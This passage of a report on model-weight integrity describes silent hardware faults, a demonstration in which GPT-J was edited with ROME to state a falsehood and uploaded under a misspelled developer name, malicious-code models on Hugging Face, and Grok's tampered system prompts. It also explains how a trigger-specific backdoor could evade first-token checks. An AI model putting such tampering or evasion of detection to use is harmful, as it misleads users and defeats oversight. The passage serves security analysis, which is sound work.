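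None of these operators reports how often a stored weight changes while a model serves users. Meta warns that a faulty chip can give wrong results to thousands of users, and that small deviations take extensive work to trace. A hash of the weights would not reveal such a chip if the weights were intact.

### Documented tampering

The best-known case of altered weights in a public repository was a 2023 demonstration by the security company Mithril Security. The company used the fact-editing method ROME to make an open model, GPT-J-6B, name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. It then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of the real developer, EleutherAI. The edit changed accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points on the benchmark the company tried. A user could have detected the edit by comparing the file's hash with the one from the real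 developer, but a hash copied from the imitation page would have matched the edited file.

In 2024, the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code. The attackers used file formats that can run code when a user loads the model, so they didn't need to alter any weights.

People have also tampered with a live service, but the known cases involve prompts rather than parameters. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on X with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

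There appears to be no public, confirmed case of an attacker altering the weights of a commercial service, but this is only weak evidence that it has never happened. Both field studies looked at the first token after a very short prompt, and a backdoor with a specific trigger could leave that token unchanged. Companies may also have no duty to disclose such an attack. California's reporting rule, for example, applies only if someone is hurt or killed.
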